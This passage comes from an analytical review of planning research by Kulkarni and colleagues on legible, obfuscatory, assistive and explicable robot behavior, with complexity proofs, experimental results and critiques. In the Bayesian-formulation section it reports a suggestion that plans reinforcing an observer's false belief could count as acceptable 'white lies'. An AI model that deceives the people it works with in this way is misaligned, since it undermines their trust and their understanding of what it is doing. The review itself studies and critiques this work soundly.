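Kulkarni and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a suitable plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete. This means that the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem description, and that the problem is as hard as any that can be solved within that limit. Their proof starts from blind planning, in which a planner must reach a goal without knowing its exact starting state or receiving any observations. Blind planning was already known to be this hard. They turn it into a legibility problem with two candidate goals, the blind planner's goal and its opposite. A plan that leaves only the real goal possible must work from every possible starting state, so it also solves the blind planning problem.

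They state the result for the whole framework, but this proof covers only legibility, because it sets k and j to 1 and any plan that reaches the true goal is 1-ambiguous.

Obfuscation is computationally easier than legibility. To show that a plan is k-ambiguous, a planner needs just one alternative plan for each decoy goal, provided all the plans produce the same observations. It can build the k plans side by side and store k states instead of a whole belief state. This takes only polynomial memory, which places the problem in PSPACE, the same class as ordinary planning. To show that a plan is legible, a planner must establish that no plan with the same observations reaches the goals to be ruled out, which may require the entire belief state. One algorithm can handle both tasks, but it is more complex than obfuscation requires.

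### A cooking robot and two sets of tests

Kulkarni and colleagues demonstrated both behaviors on a Fetch robot that had to add sugar to a cup, with salt as the decoy. To hide the ingredient, the robot used an unlabeled container and distracted the person by asking them to stir. To reveal it, the robot asked the person to pass the labeled sugar. The designers had written separate "obfuscated" and "legible" versions of the pickup action, so the demonstration shows that a robot can carry out such plans but gives little evidence of how well the planner discovers them.

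The preprint also reports tests on 35 simulated problems with k = 5 and j = 3, so legible plans had to rule out two of five candidate goals. The table gives average times and average numbers of observations.

| Domain | Problems | 5-ambiguous plans | 3-legible plans | Legibility problems unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 15 | 32.2 s, 9.33 observations | 204.1 s, 6.90 observations | 3 |
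| Storage | 10 | 37.7 s, 7.83 observations | 14.2 s, 5.27 observations | 0 |
| Gripper | 10 | 56.5 s, 6.88 observations | 383.2 s, 6.75 observations | 1 |

The planner also failed to solve two Storage problems when it looked for ℓ-diverse or m-similar plans. Kulkarni and colleagues call all these cases unsolvable, but their program ran only the first round of the search. The completeness proof does not apply to that program, so its failures do not prove that no plan exists.

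The published version replaces these tests with 150 problems, 50 in each of three domains, and lowers the settings to k = 3 and j = 2. It also compares the results with ordinary optimal plans. Its program found most solutions in the first round, although it ran further rounds. The averages below leave out 25 problems that exceeded the 20-minute limit.

| Domain | Optimal plan | 3-ambiguous plan | 2-legible plan |
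|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 9.60 steps, 1.0 s | 12.33 steps, 196.9 s | 12.40 steps, 213.7 s |
| Logistics | 23.74 steps, 8.3 s | 28.63 steps, 206.1 s | 27.25 steps, 247.9 s |
| Driverlog | 11.16 steps, 1.5 s | 14.33 steps, 145.0 s | 13.50 steps, 186.1 s |

Obfuscation made plans 21 to 28 percent longer, and legibility made them 15 to 29 percent longer. In the preprint, obfuscated plans were longer than legible ones in every domain, but in the published Blocksworld results they were about equal. Planning took roughly 25 to 215 times as long as finding an optimal plan. Some of the time for obfuscation was spent protecting against adversaries who rerun the planner.

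These figures don't show how much ambiguity or clarity the extra steps added, because neither version reports how many goals the optimal plans would have left possible. The legibility requirement in the published tests was also lenient, since the planner had to rule out only one of three goals. Neither set of tests used j = 1, the setting in which the observer learns the goal, and neither measured what human observers inferred.

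### Clear at the end or clear from the start

Both versions of the paper say that a cooperative agent must communicate its intentions "as quickly and clearly as possible", but the definition of a j-legible plan does not include speed. It assumes an offline observer, who receives the observations after the robot has finished, and it counts only the goals still possible at the end.

In an example from the preprint, a robot can build either a chair, from a seat, a back and legs, or a table, from a surface and legs. The observer sees which type of part the robot is holding. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend that a robot building a chair start with the seat or the back, because legs would fit either goal. But a plan that starts with the legs is also 1-legible, because the observer will have seen the seat by the end, so the search does not favor the order that reveals the goal earlier.

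This is a limitation for legibility but not for obfuscation. If k plans for different goals fit the complete sequence of observations, they also fit any beginning of it, so a k-ambiguous plan keeps at least k goals possible throughout, even for someone watching live. A j-legible plan guarantees clarity only at the end, which is enough for a supervisor reading a log but may be too late for a teammate who has to decide what to do next.

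Earlier research on robot motion emphasized making the goal clear early. In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa had robots depart from the expected path to convey their intent. Their measure averages the probability that an observer assigns to the true goal over the whole movement, weighting the early part more heavily. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) describes the equivalent for task planning, where the first actions of a legible plan make the true goal as probable as possible.

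Kulkarni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati acknowledge the issue in a later book but don't resolve it. In an early chapter, they call a path through a grid "not legible" because all three goals are likely in its initial stages. Under the formal definition two chapters later, the same path would be perfectly legible if the observer could see where it ended. They suggest an online version that would score every initial segment of a plan, but their algorithm is for the offline case.

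In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) score a plan's legibility after each action, with a formula that lets a designer give the early steps more weight. For each candidate goal, they compare the cost of the best plan with the cost of the best plan that includes the actions seen so far. The more those actions would add to the cost of reaching a goal, the less probable that goal becomes. Their program generates up to 200 plans for the true goal and selects the one with the best legibility score after a penalty for length.

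In tests on nine domains with no length penalty, the selected plans scored 54 percent higher than optimal plans on average, but they were also about twice as long. A small penalty reduced the gain to 16 percent and the extra length to 36 percent, while a larger one nearly eliminated both. In Blocksworld without a penalty, plans grew to about six times the optimal length, partly because the robot could raise its score by repeating loops of actions.

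Persiani and Hellström's method can reward early clarity, but they weighted every step equally in these tests, so the results do not show what favoring early steps would achieve. The method also falls outside the framework that Kulkarni uses for both friends and adversaries. They simulate a poor sensor by randomly deleting parts of the observed actions instead of using Kulkarni's belief states, and they do not attempt obfuscation.

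## Adversaries who rerun the planner, mixed observers and uncertain beliefs

The belief-state search assumes an observer who only watches through a known sensor and rules out goals, but Kulkarni and her co-authors also studied four situations that don't fit this assumption. An adversary might have a copy of the robot's planner, or might be watching alongside one of the robot's teammates. A person might have a task of their own that the robot could make easier, or might decide that the robot is doing something they had never thought of.

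### An adversary with a copy of the planner

A k-ambiguous plan guarantees that at least k goals fit the observations, but not that the planner would have produced those observations for each of the k goals.

Suppose a robot is fetching either a red or a blue parcel, and an adversary can detect only whether it moves, waits or lifts something. The planner produces "move, move, wait, lift" for the red parcel and "move, wait, move, lift" for the blue one. The robot could fetch either parcel with either sequence, so both plans are 2-ambiguous. But an adversary who sees "move, move, wait, lift" can run the planner once for each parcel, and only the run for the red parcel will match. The adversary can rule out every goal for which the planner would have produced different observations, which may leave only one.

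*Resource Bounded Secure Goal Obfuscation* addressed this kind of adversary in 2018, and Sreedharan and colleagues describe a defense in their book. The robot picks a random set of k candidate goals that includes its true goal. It then picks one goal from the set at random and runs the planner as if that were the true goal. The resulting observations fit at least one plan for every goal in the set. The robot keeps all these plans and carries out the one that reaches its true goal. An adversary who reruns the planner can discover which goal the robot used, but the robot was equally likely to use that goal whichever of the k goals was real.

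Sreedharan and colleagues conclude that even an adversary with unlimited computing power can identify the true goal with a probability of at most 1/k, "provided the goals are independent". The bound also requires the adversary to consider the goals equally likely beforehand, because the random choice doesn't erase prior beliefs. An adversary who thought the red parcel three times as likely as the blue one will still give it a 75 percent chance afterward, above the 50 percent bound for k = 2.

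Kulkarni later co-wrote *Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings* (2023), which describes how a hidden defender can manipulate its environment to undermine an attack. The paper treats the defender's choices as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions with uncertain outcomes.

### A teammate and an adversary watching together

When a teammate and an adversary watch the same robot, it has to make its goal clear to the teammate while keeping the adversary confused about it. Kulkarni and colleagues call this the mixed-observer controlled observability planning problem. Each observer has their own sensor model and belief state. Both know the n candidate goals, but not which one is real.

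In their example, two packages are at factory A and two are at factory B. A truck has to deliver two of the four, so there are six possible pairs. The teammate's barcode database shows which factory each package came from, but not which of that factory's two packages it is. The adversary cannot tell any of the packages apart.

If the truck takes one package from each factory, the teammate is left with four possible pairs. If it takes both packages from factory A, the teammate knows exactly which pair is on board. The adversary considers all six pairs possible in either case. Kulkarni and colleagues score a plan by its goal difference:

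GD = (goals possible for the adversary − goals possible for the teammate) / (n − 1)

Taking one package from each factory scores (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4, and taking both from factory A scores (6 − 1)/5 = 1, the highest possible.

The example doesn't quite fit the formal definition, in which the goal is fixed and the planner chooses only how to reach it. The candidate goals are specific pairs and the two plans deliver different pairs, so they cannot both reach the true goal. The truck is therefore choosing which goal to pursue.

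Goal difference can also give very different plans the same score. With six candidate goals, a plan that leaves the adversary with two possible goals and the teammate with one scores 0.2, although it hides very little. A plan that leaves them with six and five gets the same score but tells the teammate almost nothing. A designer can exclude such plans by requiring at least k possible goals for the adversary and at most j for the teammate.

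Kulkarni and colleagues compute plans in two ways. One is an integer program, which describes the problem with a large number of yes-or-no variables, such as whether the robot takes a certain action at a certain step, or whether the teammate considers a certain state possible. A solver then finds the plan with the highest goal difference for a fixed number of steps. The other extends the belief-state search, so that each node contains the robot's actual state, s, the adversary's belief state, b_X, and the teammate's, b_C. Its heuristic joins parts of the two earlier ones:

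h = dist(s, true goal) + dist(b_X, k − 1 decoys) − dist(b_C, n − j goals to rule out)

The original legibility heuristic had a term that drew a friendly observer toward false goals, and this formula omits it. The search accepts the first plan that meets the limits k and j, so it does not look for the highest goal difference.

They tested both methods on three small domains, with 30 problems in each and three candidate goals per problem. One robot moved around an 8-by-8 grid, one pushed a box and one collected cans for recycling. The integer program achieved a higher average goal difference in all three domains, but it was slower and produced longer plans. It could not run on Blocksworld, Logistics or Driverlog, so they tested only the search there, with five candidate goals and both k and j set to 3. The average goal difference was 0.26 in Blocksworld, 0.24 in Logistics and 0.36 in Driverlog.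 Seven of these 90 problems exceeded the 20-minute limit.

With five candidate goals, each extra goal that remains possible for the adversary adds 0.25 to the score. The adversary therefore had only about one more possible goal than the teammate in Blocksworld and Logistics, and about 1.4 more in Driverlog.

These scores were still better than those of the older programs, which planned for only one kind of observer. Kulkarni and colleagues also credit their search with avoiding negative scores, but in these three domains the sensors should have made negative scores impossible for any plan. The teammate received the same information as the adversary, plus some details about the objects. If both started with the same beliefs, the teammate could never end up considering more goals possible than the adversary did.

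A plan that meets the limits also guarantees that the adversary can infer the true goal with probability at most 1/k, and the teammate with probability at least 1/j. Both bounds require that the goals are equally likely and that the robot knows both sensor models. If the adversary has secretly copied the barcode database, for example, the truck's best plan reveals everything. The adversary's bound also assumes that they cannot rerun the planner, because the mixed-observer search does not include the random choice of goal that makes obfuscation secure.

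### Helping someone who has not asked

A teammate may also have work of their own. In *Planning for Proactive Assistance in Environments with Partial Observability*, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2021) consider a robot that helps a person who isn't expecting help. In their example, a rescue commander has to find a medical kit but doesn't know which room it is in. A robot on the same floor knows where the kit is and has to take a fire extinguisher to room E anyway. It puts the kit in its wagon, shows the commander the contents and leaves the kit in room E. If the robot didn't show the contents, the commander would have no reason to look in room E first.

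The robot acts first, for t steps, and then the person makes a plan based on what they believe at that point. The robot chooses its actions to minimize

α · t + (1 − α) · ΔC

where ΔC is the person's cost with help minus their lowest cost without it, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The number of steps matters because the person has to wait and follow what the robot is doing. ΔC must be negative, and t must stay below a limit.

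The person must also be able to recognize the saving. The constraint for this seems to contain an error, because it sets the cost of the person's new plan equal to ΔC, which is negative. The algorithm more sensibly checks whether a plan based on the person's own beliefs reaches their goal at a lower cost than if they worked alone.

The best-first search that finds legible and obfuscatory plans is hard to use here because the designer does not know in advance which beliefs would help the person most. Kulkarni and colleagues instead use Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many sequences of robot actions and concentrates on those that have turned out well. For each sequence, a separate planner predicts the person's response by looking for a plan that works in every state the person considers possible.

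The table gives the person's cost, with the length of the joint plan in parentheses.

| Problem | Without help | With help, α = 0.2 | With help, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverlog 1 | 7 | 3 (8 steps) | 4 (6 steps) |
| Driverlog 2 | 8 | 5 (11 steps) | 5 (7 steps) |
| Driverlog 3 | 9 | 3 (9 steps) | 4 (7 steps) |
| Rescue 1 | 15 | 3 (14 steps) | 5 (8 steps) |
| Rescue 2 | 15 | 4 (12 steps) | 7 (10 steps) |
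| Rescue 3 | 12 | 4 (13 steps) | 4 (7 steps) |

Help reduced the person's cost by 37.5 to 80 percent. The rescue figures probably overstate the average benefit, because a plan that has to work wherever the kit might be must include a visit to every room. A real commander would stop searching after finding it.

Kulkarni and colleagues also ran two studies with online participants, 31 in one and 27 in the other after excluding people who had misunderstood the task. Each participant saw two illustrated scenarios that differed in a single action. In the study with 31 participants, the robot showed what was in its wagon in one scenario but not in the other. When it did, 25 participants thought it was helping, compared with six when it did not. On a workload scale where 7 meant "very easy", their average rating rose from 3.22 without the action to 5.96 with it.

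In the other study, the commander had to find all the medical kits on the floor. The robot collected two, left one in room E and took the other away. In one version, it also announced that the other four rooms were empty. The announcement raised the number of participants who thought the robot was helping from 6 to 24 out of 27, and the ease rating from 2.74 to 5.55.

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that both revealing and hiding information reduce a person's workload. Their studies support only the claim about revealing, because the action they added or removed always revealed something. The robot hid the second kit in both versions of its scenario. Such hiding also has a drawback they did not measure, since a commander looking for every kit never learns there was another.

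### An observer who might be wrong about the robot

In the work on legibility and obfuscation, the observer cannot conclude that their list of candidate goals is wrong, however strangely the robot behaves. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, let the observer reach that conclusion. Their observer assigns probabilities to several models of the robot, each of which can include a goal, and updates them as the robot acts. An extra model, M₀, stands for anything the observer has not thought of. Under M₀, every behavior has the same small probability, as if the robot were acting at random. The observer initially considers M₀ unlikely.

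For the ordinary models, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest a common assumption from psychology and robotics, that people expect cheaper behavior to be more likely:

P(τ | M) ∝ e^(−β · C(τ))

Here τ is the robot's behavior, C(τ) is its cost under the model M, and β controls how strongly the observer expects low costs. Each kind of interpretable behavior then becomes a probability, given the behavior seen so far:

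Explicability: 1 − P(M₀ | τ)

Legibility: P(true goal | τ), leaving out M₀

Predictability: P(the robot's remaining actions | τ)

The older definitions are special cases. If the observer has one ordinary model and judges the whole plan, explicability depends on how much more the plan costs than the best plan in that model. Kulkarni's simulations of environment design use a score based on this extra cost. If the observer rules out M₀ from the start, legibility is the probability of the true goal, as in Dragan and Srinivasa's work on robot motion. Predictability matches its older definition if the observer also knows the robot's real model.

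Obfuscation is then measured by entropy, which is higher when the observer's belief is spread more evenly over the possible models. Entropy can differ even when the number of possible goals is the same. If an observer of the 3-ambiguous blocks plan weights each goal by the number of states in which it holds, the entropy is 1.25 bits, equivalent to about 2.4 equally likely goals instead of three.

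Adding M₀ also changes which plans count as legible. Suppose an observer gives a 49.5 percent chance each to "the robot is fetching coffee" and "the robot is fetching mail", and 1 percent to M₀. The robot then makes a long detour, after which it can no longer reach the mail. The detour had a probability of one in 10,000 under the coffee model, zero under the mail model and one in 100 under M₀. Without M₀, the observer would be certain that the robot wanted coffee. With M₀, the probability of coffee falls to 33 percent, and the observer thinks another explanation is more likely. Persiani and Hellström's planner could raise its legibility score by repeating loops of actions, and those loops might have the same effect on people.

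An earlier version of the paper, *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020), tested three predictions of this kind with online participants, using pictures of an office robot on a grid.

They predicted that a plan would seem more surprising if the robot had passed up more plans close to the expected one. The 22 participants who passed a comprehension check rated their surprise at 8.23 out of 10 when there were more such plans and 7.59 when there were fewer. The difference was small but statistically significant (p = 0.04).

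They also predicted that a path would be equally explicable whether it fitted one goal or two. Average surprise on a seven-point scale was 2.22 for a path that fitted two goals and 1.87 for a path that fitted one. The difference was not significant (p = 0.4), but with only 32 and 31 people in the groups, this is weak evidence that the paths are equally explicable.

The clearest result supports their prediction that inexplicable plans are also illegible. When the robot took an odd path that ruled out the mail, 27 of 30 people thought it wanted neither mail nor coffee. When it took a more natural path toward the coffee, 28 of 31 guessed correctly. However, Sreedharan and colleagues had told everyone that the robot might have other tasks, and had added a plant and a trash can to the picture. They had no comparison group without these hints, so it is unclear how often people would think of another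 explanation on their own.

The Bayesian formulation can also measure whether a plan reinforces a false belief, which the earlier formula for explicable plans could not. It scores behavior as more deceptive when the observer gives less probability to the robot's real model. If the observer never considered that model, an explicable plan gets the highest possible deception score. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that such plans could count as white lies, because the robot is only trying to make the interaction easier.

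M₀ can show that the observer has stopped believing the models on the list, but not what they believe instead. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that this would matter in longer interactions, where the robot would need to identify the observer's new belief to respond to it.

### How much one algorithm covers

Kulkarni claims that a single algorithmic framework covers explicable, assistive, legible and obfuscatory behavior, but the methods in her papers support this claim for only some of these behaviors.

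| Behavior | Method | Tracks the observer's belief state |
|---|---|---|
| Legible or obfuscatory | Belief-state search with a different goal test and heuristic for each | Yes |
| Securely obfuscatory | The same search, run on a randomly chosen goal | Yes |
| Mixed | The same search with two belief states, or an integer program | Yes, for both observers |
| Assistive | Monte Carlo tree search and a separate planner for the person | Yes |
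| Explicable | Reconciliation search, which compares plans under M_R and M_H | No |

Assistive behavior shares the sensor model and the belief updates, but not the search. Explicable behavior shares neither and would be hard to add. When the parcel robot takes the corridor, its colleague is surprised but knows that the route is possible, so a belief-state search would update the robot's position without registering the surprise. If the robot did something that M_H ruled out, no state would fit the observation and the belief state would be empty, which the search can't interpret.

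The Bayesian formulation can handle both cases, because an unexpectedly costly route makes M₀ more likely and an action that every ordinary model rules out leaves M₀ as the only explanation. But the formulation unifies only the measures, not the algorithms. The 2020 version describes plan generation as the next step, and the 2021 version defines a general planning problem but gives no method for solving it. That problem also assumes the observer sees the robot's states and actions directly, so it has no sensor model and leaves out the limited perception that Kulkarni's belief-state search depends on.
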